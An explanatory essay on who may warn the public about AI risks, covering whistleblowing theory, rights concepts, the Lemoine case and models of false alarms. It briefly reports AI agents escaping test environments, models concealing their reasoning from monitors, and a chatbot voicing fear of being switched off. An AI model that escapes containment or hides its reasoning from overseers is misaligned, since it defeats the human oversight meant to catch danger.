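# Who may warn the public about AI risks: professional bodies, practitioners, safety researchers and company insiders

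## What a public warning is, and what it means to have standing to give one

A public warning is a statement to the public that a danger exists or is greater than people have heard. Doctors, engineers and scientists have long warned the public about medicines, reactors and epidemics, and in recent years people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) have done the same for AI. A warning often contradicts an official reassurance, which is a statement by a government, or by the company responsible for a risk, that the risk is absent, small or under control.

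In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, announced on X that he was resigning. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that he accused Anthropic and its chief rival, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives", and that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two days later, reporters asked President Donald Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (Business Standard) reported that he answered, "No, I don't have any," and that he was concerned about losing the lead over China.

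Calling a statement a warning or a reassurance doesn't imply that it is correct. Reassurances also differ in how much they deny. The following week Trump told a technology conference by telephone that the idea of AI taking over the world was a hoax, which denies the risk outright. But he also said in the same call that "we have to be careful", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*, which is closer to claiming that the risk is under control.

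The companies offered little reassurance in this dispute. LBC's *Trump dismisses call for AI slow-down* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace and that the heads of OpenAI and xAI backed him. So the reassurance came from a government that does not build the systems, and it contradicted people who do. But the government did not necessarily know less on every point, since US intelligence agencies examine some of the most capable general-purpose models ("frontier models") before release, under a voluntary arrangement that TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) describes.

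### Acts that resemble a public warning

Whistleblowing is the act people most often confuse with a public warning. A whistleblower is a member or former member of an organisation who discloses wrongdoing or danger within it to someone able to act. The disclosure need not be public. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an OpenAI employee who foresees that a model could break out of its test environment, as one did that summer, and tells a government body beforehand. This employee is a whistleblower but has not warned the public.

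Coxon did nearly the reverse. He spoke to the public, and mostly gave his judgement about where the technology is heading. The closest he came to disclosing an inside fact was his report that the teams building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) refers to "an Anthropic whistleblower", presumably Coxon. This loose use of the word is harmless in ordinary conversation, but it can mislead people into thinking that whistleblower law would cover what he did.

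Expert advice to government differs from a public warning because it goes to officials, who decide what to do and how much to pass on. Someone who examines an unreleased model for an intelligence agency and finds it dangerous reports to the agency, and the public may never hear of it. A government can also receive advice about a danger while it is reassuring the public. In November 2026, two months after the "hoax" remarks, members of Trump's AI task force met to discuss cyberattacks involving autonomous AI agents, IBTimes UK reported. The meeting doesn't refute the president, since an attack on a bank's computers is very different from a takeover of the world, but people who heard only his telephone call would have known little about what his advisers were working on.

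Some statements that look like advice are really public warnings. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, said Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. The remark is about lawmakers, but Hinton made it publicly, so it works as a warning whether or not any lawmaker asked for his opinion.

Advocacy is a call for some measure. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, responded to Coxon by saying he would introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Someone can believe the danger is real and still oppose a pause, perhaps for fear that China would not pause, or want a pause to protect jobs while thinking the talk of extinction is silly. In practice people combine warning with advocacy, which probably makes their warnings less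 persuasive, because listeners who dislike the proposed measure will be tempted to disbelieve the danger.

That leaves resignation in protest, a refusal to go on taking part. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, left Google DeepMind in the summer of 2026 after Google signed a deal with the Pentagon that in his view lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*, he had first rallied more than 250 employees behind a petition and sent management a 25-page alternative proposal. Google responded with a common type of official reassurance, a promise about its conduct. It said it still opposes the use of AI in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner replied that the promise binds nobody. His complaint at that point was about what he was willing to take part in, and he could have made it by leaving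 quietly.

Coxon resigned and warned the public at the same time, but these are separate acts. Evan Hubinger was still working at Anthropic when he replied to Coxon that he personally put the chance of such a catastrophe above 10% within the next decade. His reply was a public warning, even though he disclosed no secret, proposed no law and kept his job.

### Four kinds of warner

A professional body is an association of people in one occupation that sets standards for them and speaks on their behalf, such as a national medical association or a society of computer scientists. It can pool what thousands of members see and have a committee spend months weighing the published evidence, but it seldom knows what happened recently inside a particular company. It has to be independent of government, which in many countries licenses the profession or delegates some of its powers to the body. It also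 has to be independent of its members' large employers, whose managers may sit on its committees and who may pay for its conferences.

A frontline practitioner is someone whose daily work brings them into contact with the people harmed, such as a doctor, nurse or teacher. A teacher might notice that four pupils in one class have stopped seeing their friends and spend every evening with the same chatbot. She knows those pupils better than a researcher would, but she doesn't know whether the same thing is happening in other schools, or whether the loneliness came before the chatbot. The school employs her, and some higher authority probably licenses her. Either could punish her for speaking out, so she needs independence from both.

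Safety researchers outside the companies study how AI systems fail, or might fail, usually from a university or a non-profit institute. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, told TVW that if humanity builds superintelligence with present methods and understanding, the result would be catastrophic. He can make that argument without confidential information because it rests on published work and on reasoning about systems that do not exist yet. But Sayidali and colleagues point out that outsiders who test actual models rely on access that the company controls and can revoke when they find something inconvenient. An outside researcher therefore needs independence from AI companies, even though they do not employ her, as well as from whoever funds her institute.

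An insider is a current or former employee or contractor who has non-public knowledge of the organisation. For example, Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, which draws on reporting by Axios, says that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were questioning whether their firms could safely release some models under development, and that some of those models had shown signs of concealing their reasoning from the people monitoring them. The accounts come from unnamed sources, and outsiders cannot check them because the information is not public. IBTimes UK adds that AI firms disclosed several escapes by their agents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Insiders could presumably have told the public sooner. Above all, an insider needs independence from the employer, even after leaving, because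 contracts and unsold shares can outlast the job.

People can move between these groups or belong to more than one. In the spring of 2026 Turner was an insider at Google DeepMind. By the autumn he was speaking from outside the company, with inside knowledge that becomes more out of date every month. A nurse may also chair a committee of her professional body, and when she speaks it matters whether she is speaking as a practitioner or for that body.

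### What "standing" runs together

Having standing to warn the public can mean that a person is free to speak, that others may not penalize her for speaking, or that people should believe her. Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918), an American legal theorist, developed concepts for distinguishing the first two, freedom and protection. The definitions below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights*.

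A person has a liberty to do something when she has no duty not to do it. (Hohfeld called this a "privilege".) She has a claim on another person when that person owes her a duty to do or not do something. She has an immunity when another person cannot change her liberties and claims.

A liberty by itself does not restrict what anyone else may do. Two people may both be free to take the last empty seat in a cinema, and whoever gets there first does not wrong the other. Similarly, a scientist may be free to criticise a company's product while the company is free to stop funding her laboratory, because neither has a duty to the other to refrain. If her "right to speak" is only a liberty, it does not limit how the company may respond. Only a claim does that, such as the claim workers have when a law forbids employers to dismiss them for describing a danger.

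A person has an immunity when someone else lacks the power to change her rights. The encyclopedia's example is a professor whose university cannot fire her for publishing unpopular views. An immunity protects her differently from a claim if the university tries to fire her anyway. If the university merely had a duty not to dismiss her, it has wronged her and may owe her money, but she is out of work. If it had no power to dismiss her, the dismissal has no effect and she still holds the post.

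Immunities also matter for gags. If an employer can impose a duty of silence by memo, it has a power over its staff's freedom to speak, and that freedom is worth little. A contract can impose the same duty if the worker signs it. Sayidali and colleagues recount that when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which put nearly $2 million in shares at risk. He kept his liberty to speak but had little protection until the company backed down.

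Credibility is the reason hearers have to believe a speaker. It is not part of Hohfeld's scheme because it is not a relation of rights and duties. A few invented cases show how much it can differ from the other two.

A retired engineer who left a chemical plant eleven years ago tells the local newspaper that the plant's storage tanks are about to leak. She is at liberty to say so because she owes her old employer no silence. But the owner has replaced the tanks since she left, so she knows nothing about their present condition and her neighbours have little reason to believe her. She also has no protection, because the firm that gives her occasional consulting work can stop hiring her without breaching any duty.

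A current employee of the plant has read last week's inspection report, which records a crack in one of the new tanks. He is right about the crack, and a sensible neighbour would believe him. But he signed a contract not to discuss inspections outside the company. Assuming no law overrides the contract, he has a duty of silence, and the company may dismiss him if he breaks it. He has only credibility, which doesn't help the neighbours while he keeps quiet.

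If a tenured professor of medieval literature announced, on the basis of a dream, that the tanks would burst in March, she would be free to say so and her university could not punish her for it, but nobody would have any reason to believe her.

Protection without liberty is the oddest combination, though a badly drafted law could produce it. Suppose a statute forbids hospitals to dismiss staff for anything they tell the public about infections on the wards, and a nurse names a patient when she speaks publicly about an outbreak. She had no liberty to give the name, because she owed the patient confidentiality, but the hospital still may not dismiss her. Liberties and claims always hold between particular parties, so whether she is free to speak depends on which party's claims are in question.

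Most attacks on people who warn the public challenge their credibility and don't affect their liberty to warn. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, has blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reported that Sacks and his fellow podcast hosts suggested that the September outcry was a coordinated operation tied to the election season. Other sceptics think that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem all-powerful, and Coxon made a point of denying that his post was a "marketing stunt". These claims about motive, if true, would give listeners a reason to discount the speaker, but they would have no bearing on whether the danger is real.

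Access to secret facts does not by itself make someone credible either. An employee who has watched an unreleased model at work knows what it did this month, but judging whether such models could kill everyone by 2030 takes a separate skill, forecasting. Turner told NDTV that fame does not make a person knowledgeable on this subject, and gave the example of Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher who in 2015 compared worrying about killer AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Turner's point is fair, and it applies to Turner and Coxon as much as to Ng.

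The same test applies to people who reassure the public. A president's office gives him an audience but no extra evidence about AI. In a University of Massachusetts poll cited by IBTimes UK, 23 per cent of Americans said that Trump had handled AI well and 57 per cent said that he had handled it poorly. The poll measures public approval of his handling of AI, but it cannot show whether he is wrong about extinction.

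### The independent right to warn

An independent right to warn is the freedom to tell the public about a danger without needing approval from a government or employer, along with protection from punishment for doing so.

In Hohfeld's terms, standing to warn has three parts. The first is a liberty, which means the holder owes neither her government nor her employer a duty to keep quiet about the danger or to ask before speaking. The second is a claim against both that they not punish her for speaking. The third is at least a limited immunity against losing the liberty, because if either could cancel it by a simple order, she would in effect be speaking by their permission. The definition leaves open the harder question of whether the immunity should also override a contract she signed knowing what it meant.

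Punishment here means dismissal, prosecution, or the loss of a licence or of pay already earned. For a professional body, it means the loss of its charter or public funds. It does not include being contradicted or mocked. Trump called the industry's warnings part of a "sick conspiracy", but none of the remarks that Basu quoted includes a threat to penalise anyone. The right still allows a government to answer a warner, and it does not oblige any newspaper to print what she says.

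It also doesn't include a right to be believed. Such a right would oblige every hearer to believe whoever held it, which would be impossible when two holders contradicted each other. Scher says that superintelligence built with present methods would end in catastrophe. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has argued that the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown and that the biggest danger is that a powerful few will control the AI through which everyone gets information. Both men are warning the public and should be free to do so, but nobody can believe them both about takeover. A warner can ask at most that her hearers look at her reasons before dismissing them, and how hard they ought to look depends on her credibility, not on her freedom to speak.

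Someone with standing to warn the public may still have to keep some secrets. An engineer can warn that a model is able to escape from its test environment and leave out the method, which would help anyone who wanted to repeat the escape. A nurse can report an outbreak without naming the patient. Even *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the 2024 letter in which current and former AI company staff asked for freedom to speak, makes an exception for trade secrets. But the details a warner withholds are often the ones other people would need to check her claim, so the more she withholds, the more the public has to take on trust.

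## When warning the public is permitted, and when it is a duty

Moral philosophers have written a lot about when an employee may, or must, make a danger public. Most of this work concerns whistleblowing, so it must be adapted to cover a researcher who reveals no document and offers only her judgement. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022), people often treat whistleblowing as needing justification, which suggests that it is wrong unless there is a good enough reason for it. Philosophers disagree about what makes it wrong and what could outweigh that wrong.

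### De George's five conditions

Richard De George, one of the founders of business ethics as an academic subject, proposed a rule of thumb for engineers and other employees of large corporations. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces it in De George's own words. An employee may go public about the safety of a product if:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. she has told her superiors about her concern; and
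3. her immediate superiors did nothing satisfactory, and she then tried every channel inside the company, including the board of directors.

She has a duty to go public if two more conditions hold:

4. she has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right and the company's policy is wrong; and
5. she has strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

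Conditions 2 and 3 mainly protect the company. The employee's managers may know something she doesn't, or may fix the fault once they hear of it, and innocent colleagues can lose their jobs over a public accusation. Under conditions 4 and 5, she doesn't have to wreck her career over a suspicion she can't support or a warning that would achieve nothing. The version taught to engineering students in TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* is wider, since it covers harm from an organisation's products or policies. That matters for AI because the danger may come from a decision about how fast to build rather than from anything on sale.

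De George wrote that employees may speak if they meet the first three conditions, but not that they must meet them before speaking. An employee who speaks without meeting all three has therefore not necessarily done wrong.

### Bok on dissent, disloyalty and accusation

The philosopher Sissela Bok paid more attention to why whistleblowing is uncomfortable. *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities* (Bok, 1980) describes whistleblowers as people who "sound an alarm from within the very organization in which they work", hoping to expose neglect or abuse that threatens the public. OStatic's *Critical Issue Analysis Does Blowing The Whistle Violate Company Loyalty?* summarises her view that whistleblowing is often justified but involves dissent, a breach of loyalty and an accusation.

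Someone who dissents in public contradicts people in authority, so she owes the public an accurate account of the facts and of how sure she is. She is also going against her own colleagues, so she should first try to fix the problem internally and go public only as a last resort, unless there is no time. And because she accuses particular people, she should be fair to them, which is a reason to give her own name.

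Bok also held that the alarm must concern a present or imminent danger. Faults in a railway that carries passengers today qualify, but possible problems in one that engineers have barely begun to design do not, because the danger is too remote and there is nobody in particular to accuse. She offered considerations to weigh rather than a test, so two careful people could apply them and disagree.

### Davis on complicity

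Michael Davis, a philosopher who works on engineering ethics, thought that De George's view, which he called the standard theory, did not fit known whistleblowers. *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (Davis, 1996) uses the case of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that built the space shuttle's booster rockets. Boisjoly argued against launching Challenger in cold weather in January 1986, but his managers overruled him. The shuttle broke apart and its crew of seven died. Boisjoly later told a presidential commission what had happened inside the company.

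*On complicity theory* (Kline, 2006) lists the mismatches that Davis found as the paradoxes of burden, missing harm and failure. The paradox of burden starts from a duty that most people accept, which is to prevent serious harm when doing so takes little sacrifice, as when a passer-by can pull a child out of a pond. Whistleblowers usually sacrifice a great deal, so this duty would seldom apply to them.

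The paradox of missing harm is that many whistleblowers expose a wrong that isn't expected to injure anyone. When Boisjoly testified, the crew were already dead, and his testimony prevented a false record. The paradox of failure is that whistleblowers rarely prevent the harm they speak about. If the duty depends on strong evidence that speaking will prevent harm, hardly anyone, including the whistleblowers we most admire, has ever had it.

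Davis therefore proposed a different basis. A person must reveal what she knows when:

- her knowledge comes from her work for an organisation that she joined voluntarily;
- she believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing;
- she believes that her work will contribute to the wrong unless she speaks; and
- both beliefs are justified and true.

On this view, the aim of warning the public is to avoid being a party to the wrong. Jing (2024) explains in *Speaking Truth to Power* that the view treats complicity as a wrong in itself, whatever its consequences. So the duty to warn does not depend on whether the warning prevents anything.

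Kline replies that the paradoxes rest on misreadings of De George's view or of the famous cases. In Boisjoly's case, the reply might be that his evidence could protect later crews, since NASA meant to fly the shuttle again. Kline's main objection is that complicity cannot explain why governments and the public protect whistleblowers. After a disclosure, the company may lose its reputation, its workers their jobs and its shareholders their money, and keeping one engineer's conscience clean would not justify those losses. This seems right about why whistleblowers are protected, but it leaves open what the engineer herself is obliged to do.

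### Can something so costly be a duty?

*Whistle-blowing and morality* (Bouville, 2007) cites interviews by Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe, who found that about two thirds of whistleblowers lost their jobs or had to retire, and that 84 per cent suffered severe depression or anxiety. Interviews of this kind probably overstate the usual harm, because an employee whose manager listens and fixes the fault rarely becomes known as a whistleblower. Still, the risk of such harm is why philosophers hesitate to demand whistleblowing of anyone.

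Bouville argues that whistleblowing cannot be both a duty and heroic, because a hero does more than duty requires. He also rejects a duty that lapses whenever the sacrifice gets too great, since that is really a choice. He points out that almost anyone could sell their house, give the money to starving people and save more lives than any whistleblower has. Hardly anyone does, so he thinks it dishonest to tell an engineer that she must give up her career.

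Davis's theory offers an answer, which is that the engineer helped to build the dangerous thing, while the homeowner did not cause the famine. Boot's *Obligatory Whistleblowing* (2019) applies the same idea to civil servants' complicity in government wrongdoing. George Brenkert, another business ethicist, also focuses on wrongdoing rather than harm, but he would excuse people whose warning is unlikely to succeed. CIO Wiki connects this exemption to a more general rule that nobody has to make huge sacrifices for other people's interests, even important ones.

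Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola avoid the question of individual sacrifice by treating whistleblowing as part of an organisation's ordinary work of correcting itself. On their account, as Jing describes it, reporting a wrong is often just doing one's job. Jing answers that this suits organisations that are already open but does little for secretive ones. It also has least to offer an employee who goes to the public, since she usually does so after the organisation has failed to correct itself.

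Even if some employees have a duty to warn the public, a society that can't protect them from reprisals is in a poor position to blame them for staying silent, though it can still permit them to speak. Martin (2025) argues in *Don't blow the whistle!* that the protection promised to whistleblowers often fails in practice.

### Two cases

Suppose a researcher at a frontier AI company believes that the company's plan to have AI systems build their successors could produce an AI that nobody can control. The plan is lawful. She has no memo or test result to prove her point, only years of watching models behave, and she expects the company to go ahead with the plan whatever she says.

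The other case is real and concerns Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google. In 2021 he began testing an experimental chatbot called LaMDA for discriminatory language. Its replies about its rights and a fear of being switched off persuaded him that it was sentient, meaning that it could feel. In April 2022 he sent executives a document setting out his argument, which they rejected. Google put him on paid leave in June for breaching confidentiality. The *Washington Post* published his claim a few days later, and he posted an edited conversation with the chatbot online. Google dismissed him in July.

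| Condition | The researcher | Lemoine |
|---|---|---|
| De George 1: serious harm | Enormous if it happens, but uncertain | Doubtful, and to the chatbot rather than the public |
| De George 2: told superiors | Can meet it | Met |
| De George 3: tried all internal channels | Can meet it | Partly: executives, but apparently not the board |
| De George 4: convincing documents | Not met | Had documents, but unconvincing ones |
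| De George 5: publicity will prevent the harm | Not met | Not met |
| Bok: accuracy | Met if she admits her uncertainty | Not met |
| Bok: present or imminent danger | Doubtful | Met only if he was right |
| Davis: knowledge from voluntary work | Met | Met |
| Davis: justified, true belief in serious wrongdoing | Disputed | Not met, in the view of most specialists |
| Davis: own work contributes | Depends on her job | Weakly |

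De George's first condition refers to harm that the product "will" do. A carmaker that sells a million cars with weak fuel tanks can be almost sure that some will burn, but nobody can be that sure of a catastrophe that happens once or never. Read literally, the condition wouldn't permit people to warn of a disaster that is possible but unlikely. It is more sensible to count a modest chance of an immense harm as serious, and on that reading the researcher may speak publicly once she has tried the internal channels. If she reveals nothing confidential and accuses nobody, it isn't even clear why she must take her opinion to the board before the newspapers.

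She has no duty to speak under De George's rule, because she has neither documents nor much hope of success. The requirement of likely success works badly when many people share a worry. Twenty researchers might each think, correctly, that speaking alone would change nothing, and so all stay silent, even though people would have listened to the twenty together.

Bok's demand for an imminent danger is a fair limit on accusations but a poor one on warnings about a technology that may be hard to stop by the time the danger is imminent. Whether the plan is lawful makes no moral difference in any of the three theories, though it can matter legally. *Filling in the Gap* (Ali, 2026) discusses an Ohio case in which the state's whistleblower statute did not help two employees because what they had reported was not a crime.

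Under Davis's theory, the researcher could have a duty to warn the public. If it is seriously wrong to impose a risk of catastrophe on people who never agreed to it, her belief that the company is doing wrong can be true even if the catastrophe never comes. But many of her colleagues would say that a careful company at the frontier makes the world safer, so whether she has a duty depends on whether they are right. She might also escape complicity by resigning quietly, without warning the public.

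De George's view that she may warn the public but doesn't have to is therefore more defensible, though what she would lose and the uncertainty of the danger justify it better than the missing document does. Davis's theory is better in one case, when the company cites her work to tell the public that its plans are safe. Her silence then helps sustain a reassurance she doesn't believe, so she has a duty at least to withdraw her support openly.

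Lemoine had far more written evidence than she does, yet his case was weaker. Engineers had trained LaMDA on human writing, including writing about feelings and fears, so it could produce sentences about them whether or not it felt anything. An impartial observer could not tell from his transcripts whether it did. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* defines a whistleblower as someone who reports what she "justifiably believes" to be serious wrongdoing, and by that standard he was probably not one.

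Lemoine's warning is easier to defend under a theory based on conscience. Richard Haigh and Peter Bowal, two legal scholars whom Jing discusses, defend whistleblowing as an exercise of freedom of conscience, and nobody seems to doubt that Lemoine was sincere. Jing objects that conscience does not reliably identify wrongdoing, citing a man who reports a woman to the church for witchcraft. The objection shows that sincerity can't make a warning credible, but Lemoine may still have been entitled to give his opinion.

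De George's rule is little help in judging Lemoine, because failing its conditions does not make speaking wrong. Davis's theory correctly implies that he had no duty to speak, but it covers only duty, so we can't use it to judge whether he did anything objectionable. Bok's account is the most useful because it lets us judge each part of what he did separately. He was free to dissent from Google's view of its chatbot. He should have been more careful about how much his transcripts proved, and publishing them was a breach of confidence that needed a better justification than he had.

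### The argument for an independent right to warn

De George, Bok and Davis all ask what an employee owes. The argument for an independent right to warn begins with what the public needs to hear, so it can also cover a doctor or an outside researcher who has no employer to betray and is complicit in nothing. It has four premises:

1. Some people hold knowledge that the public needs.
2. Those who reassure the public have an interest in calm or in profit.
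3. The public cannot get the knowledge otherwise.
4. Warnings improve decisions on balance.

Therefore these people should have an independent right to warn. The conclusion also relies on the unstated moral assumption that a party with an interest in keeping people calm should not decide who may alarm them. The fourth premise depends on the record of false and missed alarms, but the other three can be examined without that record.

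The first premise, that the people giving the warning know something the public needs, is open to doubt. Lemoine, for example, knew LaMDA's output very well but had no special ability to tell whether a machine can feel. Forecasts about AI raise the same problem, since experts with similar knowledge reach opposite conclusions and at least some of them must be badly wrong. If "knowledge" means settled truth, the premise is false for much of what AI researchers warn about.

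A weaker version of the premise can survive, which is that some people have evidence or informed judgement that the public needs. Disagreement among experts is itself worth knowing about, particularly if officials have implied that the experts agree. The limits of expertise apply equally to those who reassure the public, so if nobody can tell whether a system will be safe, the government can't either.

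The weaker premise does not remove another limit on expert authority. An engineer may be able to estimate that a reactor has a one in ten thousand chance of a serious accident each year, but whether that is too high depends on what people value and what they would give up to avoid it. She ought to be free to speak about both, but she speaks about the second as a citizen, because her training gives her no extra authority on it.

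People who reassure the public usually have an interest in calm or profit. A company wants to sell its product, and a government may want to avoid a panic, win an election or stay ahead of a rival country. But AI companies don't always reassure. Anthropic's chief executive, for example, called for a slower pace. People who warn have interests too, including fame, research funding and the approval of friends who are already worried.

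The second premise only has to show that officials and companies have motives that can conflict with telling the truth. That is enough to deny them a veto over other people's statements. The warner's mixed motives matter less here because she isn't asking for power to silence anyone.

The company might reply that its employee owes it loyalty even if its motives are commercial. According to Oxford University Press's summary of the debate over Bok's account, the philosopher Ronald Duska argues that a company is not the sort of thing anyone can owe loyalty to. Another philosopher, Robert Larmer, argues instead that an employee who tries to stop her company from doing wrong can be loyal to it, much as a friend can be loyal by taking away a drunk man's car keys.

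Larmer's reply works best when the warning is good for the company in the long run. It doesn't help a researcher whose warning, if accepted, would end the company's main business. Duska's position seems too sweeping, because even if nobody can owe loyalty to a company, the researcher's colleagues may have trusted her with their plans and livelihoods. It is better to admit that she owes them something, but that this obligation weighs little against a real threat to many lives. The loyalty objection doesn't apply to professional bodies or outside researchers unless they have accepted obligations of their own to the company.

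**Could the public find out some other way?** *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2026; written around 2019) gives several reasons to think that the public often can't. Companies treat their algorithms as secret property, and courts have often refused to let criminal defendants see the source code of software that produced evidence against them. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, alleged that a Facebook tool let employers show job advertisements only to men. The group's lawyers struggled to identify the women affected, because users can't know about advertisements they never saw.

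Katyal also describes Christopher Wylie, who told the press how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from about 50 million Facebook profiles. He risked being sued under his non-disclosure agreements for speaking out, and federal inquiries followed his disclosure. Regulators or journalists might have learned the whole story without him, but probably later. The third premise would be more accurate if it said that the public would otherwise learn too late or not at all. Outside testing and compulsory reporting weaken this premise, and with enough of both, an insider's warning might add little.

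The premise fails as stated for outside safety researchers and professional bodies, because most of their evidence is already in published papers. The public lacks the ability to interpret that evidence, since few people can read forty technical papers on how AI models deceive their testers and judge whether the results are alarming. This is a reason to let the people who can read them speak freely, but it doesn't support a right to disclose anyone's secrets.

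One objection to warnings from insiders is that they may breach confidentiality. Firms need to share plans with their staff, and people need to know that others won't expose their private affairs. Minnesota State's *Confidentiality and its limits* warns against confusing private information with secrets, and the two should be treated differently. A patient's diagnosis is private because other people could use it against him, while a training method is a trade secret because a rival could copy it. Neither reason applies to the bare fact that a product is dangerous, so an insider can often give the warning and keep the rest confidential. But a company may claim that even the existence of a danger is a secret, so it shouldn't be the only judge of what its confidentiality promises cover.

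A government can add that voters chose it, not the warner, to decide what to keep secret and which risks to accept. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, takes this seriously. She calls the unauthorised taking and disclosure of classified information "political vigilantism", because the person crosses a boundary around state secrets to challenge how others use power. She thinks it can still be justified if the person acts within suitable limits and reveals something the public ought to know and deliberate about.

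Most public warnings do not take decisions away from elected officials. If a society of computer scientists contradicts a minister, he can hear the warning and still go ahead, and voters can judge him for it. His authority to decide does not entitle him to control what voters hear before they judge, and a company has even less claim to such control, since nobody elected it. The democratic objection still applies when a warner discloses classified material, such as the findings of a secret government test of a model.

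## False alarms, missed alarms and the cost of reassurance

The last premise of the argument for an independent right to warn is that warnings improve decisions on balance. A false alarm, a warning of an unreal danger, can waste money, frighten people and make them less willing to listen next time. A missed alarm is a failure to warn of a real danger. If people warn on weaker evidence, they will raise more false alarms but miss fewer real dangers, so we need a way to judge how many false alarms are worth accepting.

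### When is a warning worth its cost?

Suppose someone thinks there is a probability p that a danger is real. If it is real, it will do damage D, and her warning would prevent a share e of that damage. If it isn't real, her warning will cost C. On average, then, the warning saves p·e·D and wastes (1−p)·C, so she should warn when

p·e·D > (1−p)·C

Suppose she puts the probability of the danger at 5%, the damage at £1,000 million, the share a warning would prevent at 10%, and the cost of a false alarm at £4 million. The expected saving from a warning is 0.05 × 0.1 × £1,000 million = £5 million, and the expected cost of a false alarm is 0.95 × £4 million = £3.8 million. She should warn, even though she thinks the danger is probably not real. If she warned in twenty such cases, she should expect about nineteen false alarms, and she would still have been right to give all twenty warnings. So a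 long record of false alarms doesn't by itself show that someone warns too readily.

If half the people who would have acted on her warning no longer believe her, e falls to 5%. The expected saving drops to 2.5 while the expected waste stays at 3.8, so the warning is no longer worth giving. A warning is worth giving only when the probability of the danger is above C/(C + e·D). That threshold was about 4% before she lost credibility and is a little over 7% afterwards, so she has to be nearly twice as sure. An opponent who damages her reputation can therefore make a sound warning not worth giving, without giving anyone a reason to think the danger is less likely.

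The rule is crude. It counts the cost of warning only when the danger turns out not to be real, but people who flee a real flood also lose a week's wages. If we count the cost of 4 in every case, the comparison is 5 against 4, so the answer here doesn't change. A more serious omission is the effect of a false alarm on later warnings, which should be part of the cost C but is very hard to estimate. The rule also adds up everyone's gains and losses regardless of who gains and who loses. The warner may lose her job to make strangers safer, which is a reason to protect her.

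The warner also has to estimate the probability. An expert who puts it at 1% gets an expected saving of 1 and, under the rule, should stay quiet, while a colleague who puts it at 20% gets 20 and should warn the public. Experts often differ by more than that in disputes about new technologies, so the rule can help them see what they disagree about, but it can't settle the disagreement.

The rule also works badly when the damage is enormous. If D is a billion, a one-in-a-million chance seems to justify a warning, and so would the dream of the professor of medieval literature who thought the storage tanks would burst. A partial answer is that hardly anyone acts on a groundless warning, so e is also close to zero. But this doesn't fully solve the problem, and people who warn of human extinction should be able to explain why the probability isn't tiny.

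Finally, we can use the rule to decide whether a warning is wise, but whether a person should be free to give it is a separate question. Freedom to warn covers many people, some of whom will judge badly, so the premise depends on what happens when all of them can speak.

### When any one of many people can raise the alarm

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe the "unilateralist's curse", which can arise when any one of several well-meaning people can do something that affects everyone. The person who does it tends to be the one with the highest opinion of the idea, who is also more likely than the others to have overestimated it. This resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, explains that the winner of an auction may have paid too much because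 everyone else thought the item was worth less.

In this model, an action has a true value V for the common good, and each of N people estimates V with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one person takes a harmful action is 1 − F(−V)^N, which approaches certainty as N grows. If V is one standard deviation of the error below zero, one person alone will act about 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one of four people will act is about 50%.

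Suppose nine researchers see the same puzzling but harmless test result, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly deciding that a public warning is justified. If each acts on her own judgement, the chance that at least one warns the public is 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87%. If they follow a majority vote, at least five must make the mistake for a warning to go out, and the chance of that is only about 2%. This is an argument for letting a collective judge, such as a professional body, issue warnings instead of individuals.

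The calculation assumes that the researchers make their mistakes independently. If all nine rely on the same faulty instrument, they will tend to be wrong together. If they always agree, the chance of a false alarm is 20% whether they vote or not, so the curse disappears and the committee has no benefit.

Voting has a worse drawback when the danger is real. Suppose the evidence is subtle and each of nine researchers independently has only a 40% chance of recognising the danger. If any of them may speak, the public has about a 99% chance of getting a warning. If a majority must agree first, the chance falls to about 27%. Majority voting is reliable only when most members are more likely than not to be right, and when a danger is new they often aren't.

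Requiring unanimous permission is worse still. Bostrom and his co-authors point out that the unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one person can block an action, as each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can block a resolution. Suppose an employee needs approval for a warning from nine managers, lawyers and officials, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly refusing it. At least one of them will block a justified warning about 87% of the time. Most organisations that require approval ask fewer than nine people, but even three would block a justified warning about half the time.

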